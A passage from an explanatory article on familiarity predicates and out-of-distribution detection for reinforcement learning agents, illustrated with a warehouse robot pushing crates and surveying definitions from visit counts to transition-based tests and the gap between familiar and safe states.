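# Familiarity predicates for reinforcement learning agents: telling whether a state was seen in training

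## Why an agent might need to know what it has seen before

A familiarity predicate is a yes-or-no test of whether a trained software agent met its current situation, or one close enough to it, during training. If the result is "unfamiliar", the agent's training record gives no reason to expect it to behave sensibly there. The agent's own software or a separate monitor can act on the result, for instance by halting a robot before its next move.

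The idea belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to control robots and to build programs that play Go and video games well.

### A robot, five crates and a hundred cells

Suppose a robot drives on a warehouse floor divided into a 10 by 10 grid, where five crates each fill one cell. The robot can push a crate into the next cell if that cell is free, but it cannot pull one. Its job is to drive from a charging dock in one corner to a loading bay in the opposite corner.

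The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's cell and the cells of the five crates. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, defines a state as a "complete description" of the world and an observation as the part of it that the agent receives. If the robot's camera reaches only two cells in each direction, two states that differ only in the position of a crate beyond that range produce the same observation. Researchers often use "state" for both the state and the observation, but the difference matters for familiarity because a test that receives only the observation cannot tell those two states apart.

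At each step the robot takes one of four actions: north, south, east or west. The floor is then in a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number set by a rule the designers chose, such as +10 for reaching the bay, −5 for driving into a wall and 0 for anything else. A transition consists of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. For example, if the robot is in column 4 and a crate is beside it in column 5, the action "east" moves the robot to column 5 and the crate to column 6. An episode is one run, which starts at the dock and ends at the bay or when the time limit is reached.

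The usual mathematical model also assumes that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) illustrates this assumption with a grid much like this one. The assumption makes it reasonable to ask how familiar a single state is, because the robot's history adds nothing to a complete description of the state.

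The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it is usually a neural network. During training, the robot or a simulation of it runs through many thousands of episodes while an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward over an episode become more likely. The engineers then freeze the network and put the robot to work, which is called deployment. The states the agent met during training are its visited set.

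The states an agent visits in training tend to cover the state space unevenly. Consecutive states are nearly the same, so a long run holds less information than its length suggests. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls training on such correlated states "myopic" because they may cover only part of the state space. Improvement can narrow the coverage further, since a robot that has found a good route mostly repeats it. Yet the agent's network produces an action for any input of the right format. If a crate appears where none stood in training, the network still outputs north, south, east or west, and the action alone doesn't show that the input was new.

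### Distribution shift, for a classifier and for an agent

A distribution is, loosely, how often each kind of input occurs. Distribution shift means that inputs occur in different proportions in deployment than in training, or that deployment includes kinds of input that never occurred in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

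For reinforcement learning, a division borrowed from earlier work separates sensory shifts from semantic shifts. A sensory shift, for example dust on the robot's lens, changes what the agent observes while the world works as before. A semantic shift changes how the world responds to actions, as when oil on the floor makes the robot slide two cells where it used to move one. In a simpler case, nothing about the warehouse has changed, but the crates end up in an arrangement that never came up in training.

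So far, an image classifier faces much the same trouble, but its errors don't change which inputs it receives next. Suppose another system in the warehouse reads labels from photographs of parcels. If it misreads one label, one parcel goes astray, and the next photograph is the one that would have come anyway. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a framework for testing detectors on reinforcement learning agents, starts from the contrast between a classifier, whose inputs come from outside, and a policy, which helps to generate its own future inputs.

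Suppose a worker leaves a crate one cell away from its usual place. The policy, which was trained on the usual layout, outputs "east" and the robot pushes the crate into the aisle. The crate now blocks the route, and the policy's next action is for an arrangement even less like those it was trained on. If the crate ends up in a corner, it stays there, because the robot can only push.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can accumulate when a policy enters states it wasn't trained on. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in those states. If errors had no effect on later inputs, a run of T steps would contain about Tε errors on average. But a single error can carry the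 policy into states the expert never visited, where it may keep erring until the run ends, so the expected total can grow as fast as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this raises the expected number of errors per run from 0.1 to as many as 10.

The larger figure is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that the total grows only in proportion to T if the policy keeps its error rate low on the states it visits and an expert could recover from any one error within a few steps. A reinforcement learning agent is more likely to meet the first condition than an agent that imitates an expert, because it trains on states that its own actions produced, including those that followed mistakes. How long this advantage lasts depends on how closely deployment resembles training. The second condition depends largely on the floor layout, since an expert could move a crate left in mid-aisle but not one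 stuck in a corner.

A robot that takes new sensor readings after each move can correct small errors. But *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that, for robots that learn from demonstrations, this feedback does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation.

Testing a policy like a classifier, by checking its predictions on recorded data, can be very misleading. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) compares a robot-arm policy with a version compressed from 12 network layers to 8. On 600 recorded runs, the compressed policy reached 99.6% of the original's accuracy at predicting the gripper's action. But when each policy controlled the arm in a simulated pick-and-place task, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the compressed one in none. In 24 attempts that Jia recorded in detail, the compressed policy moved the object 18 times and grasped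 it 11 times, but never brought it to its target.

In Jia's interpretation, the policy remained sound in some regions of the state space but was deficient in others. More training on the old data did not help, but replacing half of that data with the original policy's runs in the test environment raised success to 18 of 36 attempts, compared with 17 of 36 for the original policy. This is one policy on one task, and the repair does not separate the effect of accumulating errors from that of a new environment. It does show that a policy can score well on a sequence of states produced by another agent and still fail completely when it acts for itself.

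### The argument for a familiarity test

Developers have checked the agent's behaviour only in the states that training and testing reached. In other states it may behave well or disastrously, and developers can't tell which from the training record. A signal that the agent has left the states they have checked is therefore useful, provided it comes early enough for someone or something to act on it.

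Developers should train the agent more widely by scattering the crates at random in every episode, which helps. But *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls it impractical to gather data on all the states a robot might encounter. Hodge and colleagues observe that full assurance would require exploring every state-action pair and finding a policy that handles them all safely. New kinds of obstacle also appear in a real warehouse after training has ended.

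The middle premise needs evidence, because neural networks often handle inputs that were not in their training data. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) provide good evidence from simulated walking robots. They trained ten agents with each of several algorithms, then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful run and counted how often it fell. The environment was the same throughout, and a competent agent had gone on to do well from each starting state.

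On Humanoid, a two-legged body that is hard to balance, agents trained with the PPO algorithm failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but they failed from 81.6% of the states taken from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture, and a map of the states visited by six of the agents showed almost no overlap between them.

On Ant, a four-legged body, the corresponding figures were about 1% and 3.5%. Unfamiliar states hardly mattered there, whereas they made the agent in the other body fall four times out of five. A familiarity test that halted Ant in every unfamiliar state would mostly have halted it unnecessarily. The signal's usefulness therefore depends on the task, and a familiar state can also be unsafe.

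Even a perfect test would only warn that a state is unfamiliar. It wouldn't help the robot in the blocked aisle choose where to drive. The robot would still have to stop, or hand control to a simpler controller or a person. Mittag and colleagues list the options as deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller, and each can itself fail.

The warning also has to come at the right moments, which is hard when an important change doesn't look unusual. In a forum discussion titled *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant imagines a factory robot that chases a part it dropped and opens the emergency exit. Daylight, sky and distant buildings look nothing like the factory, so a detector flags the scene as unfamiliar and a low-level controller stops the robot. Another participant replies with the case of a new machine on the factory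 floor that has some AI of its own. The robot never trained alongside such a machine, and its training may be no guide to dealing with one, but the machine may look ordinary enough to pass as familiar.

### Other names for the same idea

"Familiarity predicate" is not a standard term. In logic, a predicate is a function that returns true or false, and this one tests whether a state is familiar. Researchers have studied nearly the same thing under several other names, each with a different emphasis.

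In the theory of exploration, the *known set* contains the states (or state-action pairs) that the agent has tried often enough to estimate what happens next. A single visit puts a state in the visited set but may not be enough to make it known.

The *support* of a distribution is the region to which it gives any weight. The term comes up most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past experience and cannot try things out. Unfamiliar actions are a concern there as well as unfamiliar states, since a policy may choose an action that the log never shows in an otherwise well-covered state. The detector in *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for instance, scores the state and the action separately against the log while the policy is still learning.

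*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of neighbouring fields by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), explains that researchers in *novelty detection* treat a novel input as something to learn from, whereas those in anomaly detection treat an odd input as an error, a fraud or an attack. Exploration research rewards the agent for finding novelty. *Never Give Up*, a paper in that field, describes a bonus that disappears as the agent "becomes familiar" with its environment. The score may be the same one a safety monitor would use, but here it encourages the agent to seek out unfamiliar states.

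*Out-of-distribution detection*, or OOD detection, is the most common label. Yang and colleagues trace the term to 2017 work on classifiers, where the typical task is to reject a picture that belongs to none of the training classes. Hodge and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning and describe it as "identifying unfamiliar situations", which is close to the meaning here. According to *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), some researchers use anomaly, novelty, outlier and out-of-distribution interchangeably, while others distinguish them, so that for a system that learned what horses look like, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty.

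A state can be in distribution without having been visited, because "out of distribution" (OOD) refers to the process that generated the training experience, while "visited" refers to what that process happened to produce. Suppose the simulator scatters the five crates at random before each episode. Every arrangement is then a possible draw, so none is out of distribution, although the robot will never have seen most of them. An OOD detector is therefore correct not to flag an unseen arrangement, whereas a strict test of the visited set would flag it.

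### What a builder has to decide

Building such a test for the warehouse robot requires a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones.

1. What goes into the description of a state, and how far may a state lie from a visited one and still count as familiar? One crate shifted by one cell might count as the same situation, or it might be the crate that blocks the aisle.
2. What should "familiar" imply about safety, if anything? A collision in training puts the collision into the visited set too.
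3. How many of the safe states can training reach? If the share is tiny, the alarm will sound nearly all the time.
4. Should the test examine single states, or transitions and longer sequences? The oil on the floor appears in no map of crates, but it shows up in where the robot lands.
5. Where does the threshold go, and how will the builder measure the alarms that were false and the strange states that slipped through?
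6. What takes over when the answer is "unfamiliar", and is it safe to switch to it in mid-push?
7. Should the agent also learn or plan to stay where it is familiar, so that the alarm seldom has to sound? That may mean giving up a shorter route to the bay because the robot has never driven it.

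## Defining what counts as a familiar state

A familiarity test needs a rule for "seen before" that a computer can evaluate, and no standard rule exists. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, report that earlier work on reinforcement learning agents had no agreed definition of "out of distribution". *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this partly to the lack of class labels in an agent's experience, which a classifier's training data does have. Researchers have filled this gap in different ways.

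Most definitions of a familiar state use one of five rules. A state might count as familiar because the agent visited it in training, visited it often enough, or visited a state close to it. It might also count because it was probable under the training distribution, or because the step that led to it resembles steps taken in training.

### An exact visit

Let V be the visited set. The simplest rule is:

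s is familiar if s ∈ V, and unfamiliar otherwise.

A program can store every state the robot meets in training and look up the current one. A match means the robot was in that state during training. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes the equivalent for a learner that predicts outputs. The learner memorises each input with its correct output and returns "I don't know" the first time any input appears. With a million possible inputs, it may do so a million times, because it learns nothing about one input from another.

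The exact-visit test has the same weakness. Moving a crate by one cell creates a new state. If the robot measures its position in millimetres, so does stopping at 3,412 mm instead of 3,413 mm, and the test would then almost always return "unfamiliar".

### A visit nearby

The obvious repair is a tolerance, and García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, define one formally. Their agent keeps a memory of cases. Each case holds a state sᵢ that the agent experienced, the action it took there and an estimate of the reward that follows. For a new state s, the agent finds the nearest stored state:

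s is known if minᵢ d(s, sᵢ) ≤ θ, and unknown otherwise.

Here θ is the tolerance and d is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the numbers that describe the two states. The agent performs the action of the nearest case if the state is known, and otherwise has no action to retrieve.

García and Fernández then set the risk of a state to 0 if it is known and 1 if it is unknown. This works only because they also assume that no known state is an error state, one where the run ends in damage. The assumption is reasonable for them because their first cases come from a controller that already does the task safely, which the agent also falls back on in unknown states. It fails for the warehouse robot, whose visited states include collisions.

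The choice of distance can also make the test misclassify states. Suppose 12 numbers describe the warehouse floor, the column and row of the robot and of each crate. Moving one crate by one cell then gives a distance of 1, whether the crate ends up against a wall or across the only aisle, so with θ = 1 the test accepts the blocked aisle as familiar. Swapping crate 1, in column 2, with crate 2, in column 8 of the same row, gives a distance of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5. The test flags this state as unfamiliar, even though the crates are identical and the floor is unchanged.

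García and Fernández acknowledge that Euclidean distance doesn't suit many problems. It works when the expected reward varies smoothly from state to state, and they kept to tasks where it had already worked, such as parking a car and hovering a helicopter. On a grid with crates, two states can differ by only one cell, yet one has an open route and the other has none. With a larger θ, the same training covers more states, but more states are wrongly treated as familiar.

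### Enough visits

If a patch of floor is slippery, one visit shows only one of the things that can happen there. R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, introduced, therefore keeps a known/unknown flag for every combination of state and action. Each flag starts at "unknown" and changes once the agent has tried the action in that state a set number of times. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, write the condition as:

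(s, a) is known if n(s, a) ≥ m,

where n(s, a) counts the tries. After m tries, the agent should have good estimates of the reward and of the chances of each next state. R-MAX treats everything unknown as if it paid the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards it.

The proof by Brafman and Tennenholtz requires m, the number of tries for each combination of state and action, to be greater than (4NTRₘₐₓ/ε)³. N is the number of states, Rₘₐₓ the largest reward, ε the permitted shortfall, and T the number of steps the best policy needs to come within ε of its long-run average reward. For an empty floor of 100 cells, with T = 20, Rₘₐₓ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 80,000³, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ tries. This bound supports a worst-case guarantee about the agent's whole future, and Strehl and colleagues concede that bounds of this kind can be too conservative in practice.

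Learning a single probability takes far fewer tries. Li and colleagues state that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses of a biased coin are enough to estimate the chance of heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. By this formula, 185 tries are enough to estimate the robot's chance of sliding on one oily cell to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. In practice, a builder would use judgement to pick m in the range of such numbers.

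The coin belongs to a framework that generalises R-MAX's flag. A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner receives inputs one at a time and returns either a prediction or "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions in a run must fall within ε of the truth, and it must return "I don't know" fewer times than a fixed bound. Each time it returns "I don't know", it observes the answer, possibly with noise.

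This definition doesn't mention visits. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent travels along a network where the cost of each link is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. It has observed a cost of 3 for a link with features (1, 1, 1) and a cost of 1 for a link with features (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second set of features from the first gives (0, 1, 1), so the learner predicts a cost of 2 for a link with those features, even though the agent has never used one. For an unused link with features (0, 0, 1), the past observations don't determine the cost, so the learner returns "I don't know."

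Calling a state familiar when past experience determines the answer is probably closer to what a builder wants than any count. But the deduction holds only if costs are weighted sums. Li and colleagues guarantee accuracy only if the true rule is among those the learner considers, and the rules in their examples are much simpler than a deep network's policy.

Forbidding mistakes can also make a learner say "I don't know" far more often. For a rule of the form "these conditions all hold", chosen from n yes-or-no conditions, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² "I don't know" outputs, while a learner that is free to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study learners that are allowed some of each.

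### Probable under the training distribution

One can also think of training as a process that generates states, some more often than others. Let p(s) be the probability it gives to s. Then:

s is familiar if p(s) ≥ λ,

for some threshold λ. *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning* (2024) uses this definition for agents that imitate demonstrations, and explicitly includes states that are missing from the dataset. A state can therefore pass because training produced many like it.

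The builder has to estimate p from the visited states, and the estimate may be poor. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect estimate cannot guarantee that low p identifies unfamiliar states. For a continuous quantity, p is a density, meaning probability per unit of whatever the builder chose to measure. If the robot's speed v in training was spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres per second, the density is 0.5 throughout, so no speed in that range counts as less familiar than another. If the builder instead records v², which is proportional to braking distance, the density becomes 1/(4v), which is 1.25 at a speed of 0.2 and 0.125 at a speed of 2. A threshold of 0.2 now flags every speed above 1.25 metres per second as unfamiliar, although the robot and its training are the same.

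Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so no threshold can separate normal points from odd ones. Another change can reverse their ranking. This doesn't happen on the warehouse grid, because its states are discrete and have probabilities rather than densities. But if the simulator places the crates uniformly at random, every starting arrangement has the same tiny probability, and any threshold accepts all of them or none.

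High density can also mislead when a state consists of many numbers. Nearly all points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions land about 10 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. The centre would pass a density test although training produced almost nothing near it. Some researchers therefore accept a point only if its log-density is close to the average for the distribution. This rule rejects the centre, but Le Lan and Dinh show that the result still depends on how the designer represents the state.

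### Familiar steps

All these rules examine a state on its own, which is no help when the floor is oily and every crate is in its usual place. Prashant and colleagues distinguish two situations. In *state-based* out-of-distribution execution, the agent reaches a state it met too seldom in training. In the *environment-based* kind, the states look the same but actions have different results. A rule about transitions can cover both:

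the step from s to s′ by action a is familiar if T(s′ | s, a) ≥ λ,

where T(s′ | s, a) is the share of times in training that a led from s to s′. If "east" moved the robot one cell in 990 tries out of 1,000 and now moves it two, the share is at most 1% and the test flags the step. If the robot never tried "east" in that state, there is no share to compute, and the test should return "unfamiliar".

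Prashant and colleagues flag a step when the new state probably differs from the expected one (or, for discrete states, from the most frequent one). A place where results were always erratic therefore counts as out of distribution, however often the agent went there. That makes sense if the aim is to catch unpredictable outcomes, but it doesn't test whether the agent has seen the state before. A robot that trained for months on an oily patch could still be flagged there.

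A transition test also has to wait until the robot has moved. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, define a measure that they call familiarity and that needs only the current state and the chosen action. Their toolkit, IxDRL, helps people see where a trained agent is competent and where it isn't. It uses K models, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience, to predict the next state. Where experience was plentiful the models should agree, and where it was thin they are likely to differ. The measure is:

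F = 1 − (2/K²) Σᵢⱼ d(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ),

where s′ᵢ is the prediction of model i and d is a distance between 0 and 1. Full agreement gives 1, and disagreement pushes F down towards −1. A threshold on F would turn it into a predicate.

The evidence for F as a measure of familiarity is thin. Only one of the study's three agents, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, had the necessary models. Its familiarity averaged close to 1 over 1,000 runs, but a high score was expected because Hopper had trained in the same environment. The study doesn't show whether F would drop in an unfamiliar environment. Models can also agree in an unfamiliar state because they share a mistake.

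The test could be extended to longer histories by comparing the last k observations and actions with sequences from training. It could then detect a robot that shuttles between two cells forever, even though each single move is familiar. But long sequences hardly ever repeat exactly. Four actions allow about a million different ten-step sequences from a single starting state, so the matching has to be loose.

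### Choices the formulas hide

Every formula above takes a state s as input, but in practice the test seldom receives one. Brafman and Tennenholtz explicitly assume that the agent always recognises the state it is in. This assumption fails for a robot whose camera has a range of only two cells.

A visit count can treat different states as the same one when the agent's observations leave out part of the state. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) counted an agent's visits to find situations it had rarely met in a version of the video game Frogger. The agent guides frogs across a road and a river. Its input has four features, one for each direction, each with one of six values such as car, log or water, so there are only 1,296 possible observations. Cars and logs get faster at every level, but the features don't include speed. A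 fast car to the east at level 5 produces the same observation as a slow one at level 1, so a visit count counts them as the same state.

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) treat how states become observations as something that can change separately from starting states, transitions, rewards and how the agent's actions are carried out. Two benchmarks they describe include changes in what the agent observes. Robust-Gymnasium disturbs observations, rewards, actions and the environment, and the methods tested on it showed substantial weaknesses. RL-ViGen varies appearance, lighting and camera view, among other things, and no method did best across all its tasks and categories.

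Every rule, including the exact-visit one, depends on how the state is described. Rounding positions to whole cells gives the exact-visit test a tolerance without anyone choosing θ. If the description leaves out the crates' weight, a state with a heavy crate counts as the same as one with a light crate. Ideally the description would include whatever changes the right action and leave out the rest, such as which identical crate is which. But listing all of that in advance requires already understanding the task very well.

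The builder must also decide whether to count visits from early training, when the robot moved almost at random. Sequeira and Gervasio leave this choice to the user of their Frogger method. Counts collected after training describe the finished policy better, but counts from training include difficulties that this policy avoids. The choice depends on what the builder wants "familiar" to indicate. If it should indicate that the agent knows what its actions do, an early visit is as good as a late one, because the effect of "east" doesn't depend on why the robot chose it. R-MAX estimates these effects from only the first m tries. If it should indicate that the policy is good, early visits are weak evidence, because training has changed the network many times since.

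A cautious builder could record when the robot last visited each state and count a state as familiar only if that visit came in, say, the final tenth of training. But a good policy makes few mistakes late in training, so this rule would exclude states that follow a mistake, including those the robot had learned to recover from.

The last choice is whether "visited" should mean "visited and learned". The count m, the KWIK learner's accuracy and the agreement between IxDRL's models all partly capture learning, but they measure how well the agent can predict, not how well it acts. A robot may be able to predict accurately that its next push will jam the crate. The builder could also require good results, such as the robot having reached the bay in most of its recent visits to the state. It seems better to record those results separately, because a monitor can steer the robot around a state known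 to go badly but may have to stop it in an unknown one, and a merged answer would not distinguish the two.

### Four hard cases

In its third training episode, while moving nearly at random, the robot wedged a crate in the doorway of the loading bay and stayed there until time ran out. It never encountered that state again in training. A year later, a worker leaves a crate in the same doorway. The exact-visit test classifies the state as "familiar", and the tolerance test does the same for it and the states around it. A count rule with m above 1 classifies it as "unfamiliar", as does a density rule with any sensible threshold. The transition rule depends on the action, because there is no record to compare if the policy now chooses "west" where it once chose "east". The count and density rules do best here, but only because the accident happened once. If the robot had jammed the doorway 200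 times before learning to avoid it, they would also classify the state as "familiar".

States that combine familiar parts in a new arrangement are harder to classify. Suppose a crate stood on the left side of a two-cell-wide aisle in half of the training episodes and on the right side in the other half. The agent now encounters a crate on each side, blocking the aisle. The exact-visit and count rules correctly return "unfamiliar". The tolerance test may return "familiar" if training included an arrangement with a crate a single cell away. A density model that treats the crates as independent assigns the new combination a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%, even though it never occurred in training. The transition rule also fails to flag the state as unfamiliar, as long as each move has its usual effect.

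*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) cites Teslas on real roads whose autopilot disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and others that braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The paper calls these *semantic anomalies*, meaning scenes in which each part is ordinary and only the combination is odd. In simulated versions of such scenes, the car stopped somewhere unsafe every time, for example in the middle of a junction.

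Their remedy is to turn the camera image into a list of objects and have a language model judge whether any of them could confuse the car. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes the same approach, using models that label each scene normal or anomalous and give a confidence score. These monitors judge whether a scene is strange for the task without checking the training record, so they are useful alongside a familiarity test but are not familiarity tests themselves.

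A test that flags every new combination will flag many harmless ones, though. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the troublemaker, is present without another, the peacemaker. Ten regulars can form 1,024 different groups, and a learner that memorises outcomes may have to see every one. A learner given the form of the rule, but not the identities of the two people, returns "I don't know" at most 90 times. After that it can predict the outcome for groups it has never seen.

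Rules that examine one observation at a time can't detect a change in hidden state if the observation matches one seen in training. If there is a new crate just beyond the camera's range, the exact-visit, tolerance, count and density rules still return "familiar". The transition rule can detect oil on the floor, or a car in Frogger that is too fast, once something has moved, but it can't detect the crate until it comes into view. A record of the last few observations helps if the robot passed the crate earlier.

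The fourth case is a language-model agent, in which a language model reads its entire context, a growing text of instructions, messages and results from tools such as a web browser, and then writes the next action. The context gets longer with every step, so it can't repeat within a run, and a different date or file name is enough to make it new between runs. Beyond a fixed opening, both the exact-visit test and the count rule, for any m, almost always return "unfamiliar".

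Counting a text as familiar when it is within some tolerance of a training text requires a measure of distance, and the number of differing words is a poor one. "Delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" differ by two words but have opposite meanings, while two ways of giving the same order may have no words in common. Defining familiarity by probability density makes longer texts seem less familiar. If the model gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability of one half on average, a context of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, whatever it contains. Averaging over the tokens removes that effect, but then one strange sentence among pages of routine text can have too little effect on the average to be noticed.

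The transition rule works rather better because it can be applied to the latest action and its result alone, for instance to check whether this tool ever returned this kind of error in training. To cover more of the context, the builder has to summarise it, perhaps by the type of task, the tools in use and the agent's permissions, and test that summary for familiarity. Two contexts with the same summary may still differ in an instruction that matters. Even the full context is only an observation of the state, since someone may have changed a file after the agent read it.

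| Rule | What the builder must store | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact visit: s ∈ V | Every visited state | Flags nearly everything in large or continuous state spaces |
| Nearby visit: minᵢ d(s, sᵢ) ≤ θ | Visited states, or a selection of them, and a distance | Accepts a small change that matters, such as a crate across the aisle |
| Enough visits: n(s, a) ≥ m | A count for each state and action | Flags safe but rare states; accepts mistakes the agent made often |
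| Probable: p(s) ≥ λ | A model of the training distribution | Gives different answers for different descriptions of the same state |
| Familiar step: T(s′ \| s, a) ≥ λ | Counts or a model of what each action led to | Raises the alarm only after the step; misses a hidden change that has had no effect yet |

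## Familiar states that are unsafe and safe states that are unfamiliar

A state can be familiar and unsafe, or unfamiliar and safe, even when the familiarity test works perfectly. The test compares the current state with those the agent has already seen, while safety depends on what happens next. Familiarity and safety often coincide because an agent spends much of late training in states it handles well.

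For the warehouse robot, harm means a collision or a crate stuck where it permanently blocks the route. A state is safe for a given policy and floor if following that policy from the state leads to no harm. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use a broader definition, under which a state is safe if at least one policy is certain to avoid failure from it. They call an action in a safe state a *fault* if it can lead to an unsafe one. Suppose a crate stands one cell short of the bay's doorway, with the robot behind it. This state is safe by their definition because the robot could back away. If the robot's policy pushes the crate into the doorway, the push is a fault, and the starting state is unsafe for that policy.

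| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Every crate is in its usual place and the robot is in mid-aisle, on the route it drives every day | The robot is on a slippery cell of its usual route, where it skids into the wall on one pass in 50 |
| Unfamiliar | A crate stands in a far corner for the first time, well away from the route, and the policy drives the usual way | A crate stands one cell from its usual place, and the policy pushes it across the aisle |

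Training can leave the risk on the slippery cell in place when avoiding the cell would reduce the reward. Suppose the designers deduct 0.1 from the reward for each step and 5 for hitting the wall. One skid in 50 passes then reduces the reward by 0.1 per pass on average, while a detour of two extra steps reduces it by 0.2. The policy that earns the most reward therefore keeps using the slippery cell, and the robot will hit the wall there again even though it has crossed the cell thousands of times.

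The crate in the far corner causes the opposite problem, because the agent wastes time by stopping in a state that is unfamiliar but safe. If training covers only a small share of the safe states, the agent wastes a lot of time this way.

### When "familiar" does imply "safe"

There are conditions under which a familiar state must be safe. Suppose the robot's current state matches a state from an earlier run exactly, in everything that affects what happens next. The robot will come to no harm if four premises hold:

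1. The earlier run continued from that state to its end without harm.
2. The floor, the crates and the robot work as they did then.
3. Each action in each state has only one possible result.
4. The robot acts as it did then.

The robot takes the same action as before, with the same result, so the next state also matches the earlier run, and so does every state after it. The robot therefore retraces the earlier run to its end, which has to be somewhere it can stay safely, such as parked in the bay.

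Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, built a controller on this reasoning, and it is the strongest case for trusting visited states. Model predictive control uses a model of the system to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Rosolia and Borrelli apply it to tasks that repeat from the same start to the same goal. After run j, their *sampled safe set* is:

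SSʲ = { xₜⁱ : t ≥ 0, i ≤ j, and run i reached the goal },

where xₜⁱ is the state at step t of run i. Runs that never reached the goal contribute nothing.

At each step the controller plans N actions. The plan must respect every constraint, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, and end in the sampled safe set, but the states in between can be new. Rosolia and Borrelli prove that, given one successful run to start from, the controller will find a permitted plan at every step of every later run. After taking the first action of a plan, it can form another permitted plan from the remaining N − 1 actions and the action that the stored run took from the plan's last state.

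In one simulation, a simplified car had to drive around an elliptical obstacle. The first run took 39 steps and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, so the guarantee didn't confine the car to its first route.

The proof relies on an exact model of the car, which few reinforcement learning agents have. It also covers only the exact states visited, not states near them. For linear systems, where the effects of state and action add up, Rosolia and Borrelli also accept weighted averages of visited states, provided the costs are convex. For other systems, they warn that the guarantees are generally lost. For example, if one run across a warehouse floor passed a pillar on the left and another passed it on the right, the average of the two paths goes through the pillar.

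### Bad endings and changed floors

If the visited set includes runs that ended badly, not every familiar state is safe. García and Fernández avoid this by assuming that no known state is an error state. They also require a safe policy to lead from any known state only to known states that are not error states. They further assume that nearby states have similar best actions, and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

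Whether a known state is safe depends partly on the tolerance θ, the maximum distance from a stored state at which a state still counts as known. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between one state and the next while a trusted controller performs the task, so a known state lies within about one step of a stored one. They acknowledge that a wrong θ can label an unknown state as known and lead to damage. The rule also doesn't account for direction, so a state may count as known even if it is closer to a wall than the stored state is.

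The builder of the warehouse robot could record how each run ended and reject every state from failed runs, but this would discard good evidence, because a run that ends with a crate jammed in the doorway may contain 40 sound moves before the bad push. Rejecting only the last state might keep an earlier one from which the jam was already unavoidable. The testing method that Schmalz and Jain build on addresses this by checking, for each state in a failed run, whether any policy could still have avoided failure. The fault is the action taken in the last state where failure was still avoidable. This calculation requires a list of every possible result of every action, which is realistic for a grid with crates but not for a robot among people.

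The second premise fails when the warehouse changes. A new coat of floor paint may lengthen the robot's stopping distance, or the company may start letting people walk in aisles that only robots used before. If the state description lists only the robot and the crates, every state still matches the training record exactly. Those states did end harmlessly in training, but they may not now that conditions have changed.

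### Three hundred harmless passes

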